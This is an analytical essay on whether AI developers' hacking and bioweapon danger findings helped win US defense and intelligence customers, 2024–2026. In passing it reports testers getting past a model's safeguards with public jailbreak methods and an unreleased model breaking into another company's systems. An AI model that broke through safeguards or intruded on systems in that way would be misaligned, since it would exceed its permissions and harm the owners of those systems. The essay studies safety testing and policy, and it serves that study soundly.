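# Dangerous cyber and biological capability findings as selling points to defense and intelligence buyers

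## Danger findings, national-security buyers and the sales question

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have tested them for abilities that could do serious harm, chiefly helping with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons. They publish many of the results and share some privately with governments, which also buy the models. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers and defense ministries have to secure their own, so a report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking may make officials at either want it. The question of whether such reports have helped AI developers win defense and intelligence customers covers a short, mostly American history, from 2024 to the end of 2026.

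In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was giving only chosen organizations access to a new model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes a Trump administration official who accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and who added, "They're succeeding." Anthropic declined to comment. The charge comes from one anonymous person and was made while Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk (a finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems, which bars it from certain contracts). It also combines three claims that need separate evidence: that Anthropic's warnings reached people in government, that they worked, and that the company issued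 them for that purpose.

### What a danger finding is

A danger finding is a developer's or tester's reported result that a particular model can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. A general warning that AI may one day be dangerous does not count.

How much the result means depends on the test. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a usable standard in its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*: a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A student, a criminal group and a state laboratory each start with some resources, and the model adds others. A tester therefore has to name the actor and the harm, then measure what the model adds to the tools that actor already has.

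Uplift trials are meant to measure that directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. The protocol study supports a danger finding about writing protocols, but not one about making viruses, which also requires laboratory work.

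In cybersecurity, findings of dangerous capability often rest on test scores. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company expected the increase to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach "high" cyber capability.

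### How a threshold works

"High" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in its safety policy and that triggers stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

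OpenAI used this procedure in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, extended its monitoring of the model, and said it would test the model's capabilities with "relevant government agencies". The safety procedure itself thus put government staff in touch with the model, without the need for a salesperson. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has shown", but a hurried buyer may miss the difference. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after another of its unreleased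 models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Anthropic sets its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons according to whom a model could help. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there may be hundreds.

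The consequences of crossing a capability threshold have become less strict over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since a February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It also concedes it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic therefore has considerable discretion in judging its own models, which is one reason outsiders are suspicious of the results.

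Anthropic's safeguards at the lower weapons threshold include filters that block dangerous requests and exemptions from those filters for trusted users. The exemptions matter for sales because they can keep a capability available to customers the developer has vetted while the filters restrict public access to it.

### One skill, several uses

Suppose a model reads the code of a widely used mail server and finds that an overlong message will spill into memory it should never touch. The model then writes an exploit, a short program that sends such a message and takes control of the machine. An observer could not yet tell whether this work was for attack or defense.

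A criminal would run the exploit against companies that use the server. The server's maker would run it on a test machine to confirm that the flaw is real and see how serious it is, then write a fix and run the exploit again to check that it fails. A spy would tell nobody, break into a foreign ministry's server, and read its mail for as long as the flaw stayed secret. These uses conflict. Once the maker ships a fix and the ministry installs it, the spy's exploit no longer works there. But the longer the spy keeps the flaw secret, the more time a criminal has to find it too.

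The defensive use is real. CSIS notes that systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. But a developer who reports that a model finds and exploits flaws has described something useful to all of these people, and the report alone doesn't show which use a government customer has in mind.

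### The buyers

A national-security buyer is a defense, intelligence or nuclear-security agency that pays for or gets access to a model. These agencies want different things.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has reason both to exploit software flaws and to fix them. US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, defends the Pentagon's systems and attacks those of adversaries. A finding about exploits therefore concerns the core work of both organizations.

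The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office works to get AI into use across the department, in planning, logistics and analysis as well as in combat. Most of these uses require a model that is generally capable, runs on secure networks and has acceptable terms of use. A hacking result is at best indirect evidence that a model meets any of these requirements.

The Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain US nuclear weapons. They need AI models for scientific computing, and they hold the classified knowledge needed to properly test whether a model's output could reveal nuclear secrets. A laboratory can therefore produce a danger finding as a tester and, separately, be a customer.

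Civilian agencies that guard infrastructure want some of the same models as national-security buyers in the strict sense. The Energy Department looks after the security of the electric grid, and the Treasury looks after the security of the financial system. Axios reported that access to Mythos would help such agencies find where companies and local governments are open to attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which warns companies and civilian departments about software flaws, has a similar interest.

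Some danger findings ought to appeal to these agencies more than others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk as coming either from lower barriers to entry for malicious actors or from a greater potential impact. An agency full of expert hackers gains little from a tool that brings a beginner up to a modest standard, because it already has those rungs, in Musheno's terms. It gains much more from a tool that finds flaws its experts would miss or works much faster than they do. An agency that defends a power grid, however, has reason to worry about beginners because there are so many of them.

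### Criti-hype

Critics of the technology industry call a related pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" (cited in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*). *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype". Sharma's example is US senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma argues that such software cannot do what its makers claim, so the senator's warning supports their sales pitch and may speed the software's use in hiring or policing. According to Umbau's *Don’t Believe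 the (Criti)-hype*, Vinsel's own examples included the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whom he faulted for uncritically repeating the surveillance industry's marketing claims.

In these cases, the person giving the warning is an outsider with nothing to sell. Later writers have extended the term to sellers who warn about their own technology. Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?*, a trade-press column from April 2026, explains that if a technology is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a customer would like to have it on their own side. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that a company that proclaims its technology could destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power", and with it the company's market value.

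Criti-hype plausibly explains how alarm might work on investors and the public, but the explanation does not necessarily apply to agencies. Criti-hype depends on an inflated claim, while a danger finding may be accurate, and an agency that buys because of an accurate finding has made no mistake. An agency may also be able to test the model before paying for it.

### What would show that a finding sold a model

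The first question is whether the finding reached someone with a say in the purchase. Publication makes this possible but does not prove it. A briefing, a test the agency ran before release, or an official's account would be much better evidence.

The next question is whether the buyer relied on the finding, either by citing it or by acting on it. An agency might name the hacking result in a contract document, or ask for access to a restricted model because of it. A contract signed a few weeks after a finding is weak evidence of reliance, since developers now report such findings with most major models and agencies sign contracts all year.

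The hardest question is whether the buyer would have acted without the finding, because of ordinary benchmarks or price, or because it was already a customer. Hacking draws heavily on programming skill, so a score that alarms a safety team may just be another sign that the model programs well. In the Axios article, a different official said that "all the intel agencies" already used Anthropic, and a Defense official explained the Pentagon's continued talks with the company by saying "these guys are that good". The Defense official was praising quality, and Anthropic might have earned that praise without any frightening result.

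A warning can attract customers or fail to, whether it is sincere or cynical, so its effect on sales doesn't show what the developer intended. Developers also have reasons to publish that have nothing to do with agencies, such as the safety policies they have adopted. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Fierce Network, offered what he called a guess that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because the product was unfinished. He predicted that the company would declare it safe just before it next needed to raise money. Anything firmer than a guess about intent would require internal messages, sales material built around the danger, or evidence that a developer played a result up to agencies and down to everyone else.

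A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. A developer called Larkfield tests a new model on 50 programs with known flaws and finds that it writes working exploits for 30 of them. Larkfield publishes the result, restricts the model to vetted customers and, in March, briefs a defense agency. In June the agency signs a $20 million prototype agreement, a flexible contract, outside the ordinary purchasing rules, for trying out a technology. The memo justifying the purchase cites the exploit result, so the finding reached the buyer and the buyer relied on it.

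But the memo also mentions that the model ranked first on an ordinary programming benchmark, and the agency had bought Larkfield's previous model, about which Larkfield had reported nothing alarming. The agency might have bought the new model on the benchmark alone. The memo is not enough to rule that in or out, because officials who have to justify a purchase list every good reason they can think of. A February budget draft that already included the purchase would suggest that the exploit finding changed little. Evidence that the agency had rejected a rival with the same programming score but no exploit result would suggest that the finding mattered. Without either, we cannot tell whether the finding affected the purchase, and an email in which Larkfield's sales chief celebrated it as the company's best advertisement ever would not change that.

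## 2024: Government testing and government buying begin together

In 2024, the US government arranged to test new AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two developers to sign up for the tests, were also starting to offer their models to defense and intelligence agencies. Some agencies had an interest in both testing and buying the models. For example, NSA specialists helped test one model's hacking ability a few months after Claude went on sale to US intelligence agencies.

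### OpenAI drops its ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. A rewrite removed "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still barred users from harming themselves or others and from developing or using weapons. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said these limits also applied to militaries, as did bans on destroying property and on "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that its policy also banned communications surveillance.

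OpenAI's written policies still prohibited much of what the NSA and Cyber Command do, so it could hardly have advertised a model to them as a tool for breaking into foreign networks. The word "unauthorized" may have permitted some of this work, since government hackers have their own government's authorization, though not the target's.

OpenAI said it made the change to make the document clearer and to be able to discuss "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as its work with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software. Defensive cyber skill was therefore part of what OpenAI had to offer from the start, but the company did not cite any alarming test result.

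The Pentagon was interested before the ban ended. The Intercept found signs that military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, had talked openly about using it to help analysts. In November 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said most products weren't "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, an obstacle that evidence of a model's danger does not remove.

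By autumn OpenAI was looking for defense work. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, describes its partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies quickly. In August, Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts, had partnered to offer services that included OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies on classified systems. The Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None named OpenAI, but Lazzaro points out that its work could be part of another company's contract. Sales through intermediaries make it harder to find out why an agency chose a model.

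### Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence agencies

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. The company had written exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The policy's bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

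The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that did not yet need the next level's stronger safeguards. In mid-2024, a serious danger finding was therefore a commercial drawback with these customers, because it would have excluded a new model from the offer, at least until Anthropic changed the terms.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that the UK government's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. Anthropic didn't give the results, and presented the testing as a sign of responsible conduct. If testing helped Anthropic sell Claude at this stage, it probably did so by reassuring agencies.

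### The August testing agreements

The American counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On August 29 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would research how to measure capabilities and risks, and the institute would work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements.

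The government bought nothing under these agreements. The Commerce Department is not a national-security buyer, but the institute borrowed specialists from agencies that are. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests before the model's December release. The testers thus included people from an agency that might want a capable hacking model.

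The capabilities they measured were modest. The institute tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 45% of them, including three cryptography challenges that none of the older models in the comparison had solved, while the best older model solved 35%. On the British institute's separate set, o1 solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, while the best older model solved 46%. The testers called their findings preliminary and noted that this version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so a better-adapted version might have scored higher.

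Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, solved 32.5% of the same 40 challenges, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions, although it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialized software. The testers also got past its safeguards in most cases with publicly known methods, a result that would be hard to use as a selling point. An NSA hacker who saw these results would have had little reason to want either model, except perhaps as a sign of what the next one might be able to do.

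### The October memorandum

On October 24, President Joe Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that dealt with both testing and buying (White House, 2024). It made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers on voluntary model testing. The memorandum divided the testing work by type of risk and by whether the tests required classified information.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
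|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | NSA's AI Security Center, to be ready within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department, to seek to be ready within 120 days |
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute | Still at the planning stage: a joint plan within 210 days and an Energy Department pilot project within 270 |

The NSA was to measure how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. The NSA has an interest in such operations itself, so it could use the same measurement to estimate how much the model might help its own staff. For biology and chemistry, the White House wanted safeguards to prevent the tests from being misconstrued as "offensive capability development", so officials evidently understood that such tests can resemble weapons work.

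The memorandum also created a way for findings of dangerous capabilities to reach senior officials. Agencies had to share test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute had to report at least once a year to the president, through the national security adviser, and to other agencies. Some of these recipients would have a say in purchases.

The White House did formally separate the two jobs. The agency considering a model for national-security use, rather than the institute, would judge whether the model was suitable. That agency could still test models before release with a purchase in mind. An agency like the NSA could therefore test a model as a threat under one provision and as a possible purchase under another.

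In the same memorandum, the White House told agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, had 30 days to set up a working group on procurement. The group was to recommend ways to speed up buying, make bidding easier for companies without experienced contracting teams, and prioritize vendors' technical capability. It was also to propose objective measures of safety and security. The two agencies were to keep talking to AI companies and investors about "emerging capabilities that would benefit or otherwise affect" their mission. Evidence that a model was good at hacking would fit that description, whether officials saw it as a threat or an opportunity.

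CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* traces the urgency to the rise of large language models and other general-purpose systems, which the White House thought could transform national-security work. This argument for buying rests on the systems' general ability, so it would have held even if testers had found nothing dangerous.

Most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office on January 20, 2025, so the memorandum is better evidence of what officials planned than of what they did. One part of the plan did begin on November 20, 2024, when the AI Safety Institute set up a task force on testing AI for national-security risks. Its members came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S.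 AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they would develop tests and run red-team exercises together. The institute chaired the task force, and several of the other members were potential customers.

### What the first deals offered

Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business on November 7. It gave US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, on a system the Pentagon had approved for secret data. The companies said Claude would help agencies process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. As evidence that the product worked, Palantir cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours.

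The announcement contains no danger finding and nothing about Claude's abilities in hacking, biology or nuclear science. The secure hosting may have mattered more than any test score. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that companies that had already mastered the government's complicated contracting rules had an advantage. Palantir and Amazon were two of them.

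OpenAI described its offer in similarly ordinary terms. On the day of the memorandum, OpenAI (2024) suggested that agencies could use its technology for scientific research, logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying and reducing civilian harm. It also mentioned its work with DARPA and a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos.

OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, announced a partnership on December 4, less than eleven months after OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use. Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) proposed combining OpenAI's models with Anduril's systems for defending troops against drones. The models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and help operators take in information quickly and respond. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, had told The Intercept in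 January that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no involvement in weapons. A system that helps soldiers respond to attacking drones comes close to what Suchman described, although its stated purpose was to protect the soldiers.

In their announcement, OpenAI and Anduril raised alarm about drones and China. They warned that if the United States fell behind in AI, it could lose its technological edge to adversaries who would use AI to threaten other countries. They cited no result showing that OpenAI's models could do something dangerous, and they called their shared commitment to safety a cornerstone of the partnership.

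Both deals were between companies, and neither announcement gave a price or named a particular agency that had agreed to buy. The announcements are good evidence of which public claims the sellers thought would appeal to the Pentagon, but weak evidence of what persuaded anyone there.

### Demonstration or precaution

The nuclear tests are the best evidence for seeing safety testing as a product demonstration. Starting in April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the work as "paving the way" for similar partnerships with other agencies, and says developers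 were racing for government contracts.

Testing a model against nuclear secrets requires running it on a classified network, which a customer with classified work also needs. The testers also spend months learning what the model can do. Both could help a later sale even if the tests found nothing alarming, so a sale would not show that dangerous capabilities attracted the buyer. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found.

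The NNSA also had a good reason to test Claude that was unrelated to buying it. A private company can't properly check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because it isn't allowed to know most of them. The known product of the tests was a safeguard. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reported that the company and the NNSA had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, to detect worrying questions about nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test on artificial examples, it caught 94.8% of them with no false alarms. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

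The memorandum contains more evidence for the precautionary reading. In it, the White House told the Energy Department to prepare to test open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, in its facilities alongside private companies' models. Free models don't need a sales demonstration, but the government had reason to test anything that might threaten it, regardless of who made the model or whether an agency wanted to buy it.

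I find the precautionary reading the better explanation of why the tests began, but it leaves open what officials did with the knowledge.

 It does not rule out that someone who tested a model as a threat later recommended it as a tool.

Claude was in the intelligence marketplace by June, before the August testing agreements. NIST published its results for Claude on November 19, twelve days after the Palantir announcement, and its results for o1 on December 18, two weeks after the Anduril announcement. Those findings were published too late to have won the deals, but private findings could have, because the testers finished their work before each model's release and the NNSA had started in April. However, no contract file or official's account from 2024 shows that an agency chose a model because of a danger finding, and the results most likely to interest a national-security buyer would have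 been classified.

In November 2024, Axios reported that it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive Donald Trump's return to office. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but kept the task force. According to NIST, more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

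## From May 2025: Biological risk findings and what a defense agency can buy

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models because of test results related to biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about one of its products two months later. These findings were more serious than any the government testers published in 2024, so if alarming results attract defense agencies, these should have attracted some. But the United States, like most countries, has given up biological weapons by treaty, and the findings were mostly about amateurs.

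### Two precautionary decisions

Most of Anthropic's weapons tests can only rule out a dangerous ability. If a model scores below a set mark, the company concludes that it lacks the ability, but a higher score only means that the test can't rule the ability out. Showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes harder experiments, usually uplift trials.

In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards but was adopting them anyway. The threshold in doubt concerned help for people with basic technical training. The next threshold concerned help for state weapons programs, and Anthropic believed its models were still "significantly far away" from it. Outside experts found Opus 4 more accurate than previous models on some weapons-related topics but still poor on other key ones. A defense ministry with its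 own microbiologists would have had little reason to buy the model for these capabilities.

On June 18, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its upcoming models would reach the "High" threshold, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. Executives also gave the warning to the press that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On July 17, the company applied the "High" label for the first time, to a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*.

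The evidence behind the label was mixed. In OpenAI's safety report for the product, *ChatGPT Agent*, seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to help graduate students with laboratory experience in particular, but it still made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. A separate group of specialists found that it gave no significant help with designing new threats beyond what existing resources offered. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold, and it used the same words about GPT-5 in August.

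Anthropic's filters added to the computing cost of every conversation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. It would be odd to impose this on paying customers only for publicity, although a skeptic could suspect that motive because neither company had to prove the danger it announced. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a large gap in the safeguards, which did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap suggests that Anthropic was not thorough, but it is weak evidence about why the company published the finding.

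### What Anthropic's planning trial measured

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

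| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The ratio is the assisted score divided by the unassisted one. For Opus 4, 63 divided by 25 is 2.52, and Anthropic's 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores. The company had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, but too close to the line for Anthropic to rule the danger out. The upper mark was a strange one for this trial. With the internet-only group at 25%, even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic also had an alternative mark, in terms of what it called raw uplift.)

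The 2.53 figure is a ratio of scores for written plans, so it does not mean that Opus 4 makes an attack two and a half times as likely. A plan can earn most of the points and still fail, and every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. If Deloitte had graded the plans only on whether they would work, there might have been no successes to compare.

Even a true success rate for plans would be only one part of the risk calculation. Suppose a person trying to make a weapon has a 1% chance of producing a workable plan, and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, which includes getting materials, doing the laboratory work and avoiding the police. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model multiplies the first figure by 2.53 and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes about 1 in 4,000. If the person already had a workable plan, the model's help with planning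 doesn't change the chance of success. If the model also helps in the laboratory, the overall chance rises by a factor of more than 2.53. The 1% figures are invented, and the trial can't supply real ones, because it measured neither how many people would try nor what happens after the planning.

Anthropic made a similar point, calling text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world and saying it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. It compares Claude with the internet because that is the easiest alternative for an amateur to reach. A government laboratory considering a purchase starts with far more, so the uplift ratio is almost no guide to what the model would add there.

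### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person trial that Musheno cited, which tested the laboratory work that follows planning. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

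Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79. The planning trial's ratio was 2.53, but the two trials measured different things. The new ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

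The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further in most tasks, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

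The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. Its members might have welcomed a large effect because it would make their models look powerful, or a small one because it would make them look safe. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started, which left little room to choose a result afterward.

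The result has not ended the disagreement about amateurs. In a RAND essay, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers rely too much on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people gain through practice, as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Five novices completed the core sequence using only the internet, and growing cells without a teacher was easier than experts had predicted. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

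Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests, often scoring well above human experts. Once every leading model scores that high, neither a buyer nor a safety team can use the tests to tell which one is more useful in lab work.

### The findings move up to experts

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was treating its best models as having crossed the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers known weapons. The open question was whether they had crossed the higher one, which covers novel weapons. In June, in the safety report *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.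 In May 2025 the company had been worried about models helping undergraduates. A model that helps people who already have money and training is much closer to what an expert agency might value.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, repeated the judgment with less doubt. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed earlier that month, across the biology and chemistry tests, and it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

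Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

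Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. For a customer such as a vaccine laboratory, a model that saves three weeks of reading and analysis is worth paying for, though its poor judgment about what is new would be a nuisance there too. Anthropic could have advertised the time saved as an ordinary research benefit without mentioning weapons.

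### What the Biological Weapons Convention leaves to buy

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its more than 180 member countries to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment for delivering such agents as weapons, bars members from helping anyone else get them, and makes no exception for deterrence or retaliation.

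The ban turns on purpose. A member country may keep a dangerous germ in a laboratory to test a vaccine against it, and may not keep the same germ to fill a bomb. The convention therefore leaves a defense agency several things to buy:

- **Detection:** tools that spot an outbreak early or identify an unfamiliar germ.
- **Countermeasures:** vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests.
- **Threat assessment:** research into what an enemy or a terrorist could make, so that the agency knows what to prepare for.
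- **Safeguards:** filters and screening that keep dangerous help away from people who shouldn't have it.

A finding that a model is dangerous can support buying defenses in general, because it suggests that more people may soon be able to attempt an attack. It is weaker evidence that the model itself is the right tool for defense. An uplift trial with amateurs doesn't measure whether the model designs good vaccines or recognizes an outbreak, which an agency would want to know before buying it.

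Threat assessment can blur the line between defensive and offensive work, because finding out what an enemy could make can involve making some of it. In 2001 The New York Times reported that US agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it went too far. An agency with a program like that might well be interested in a model that helps experts design something new, and would have good reason to keep that interest secret.

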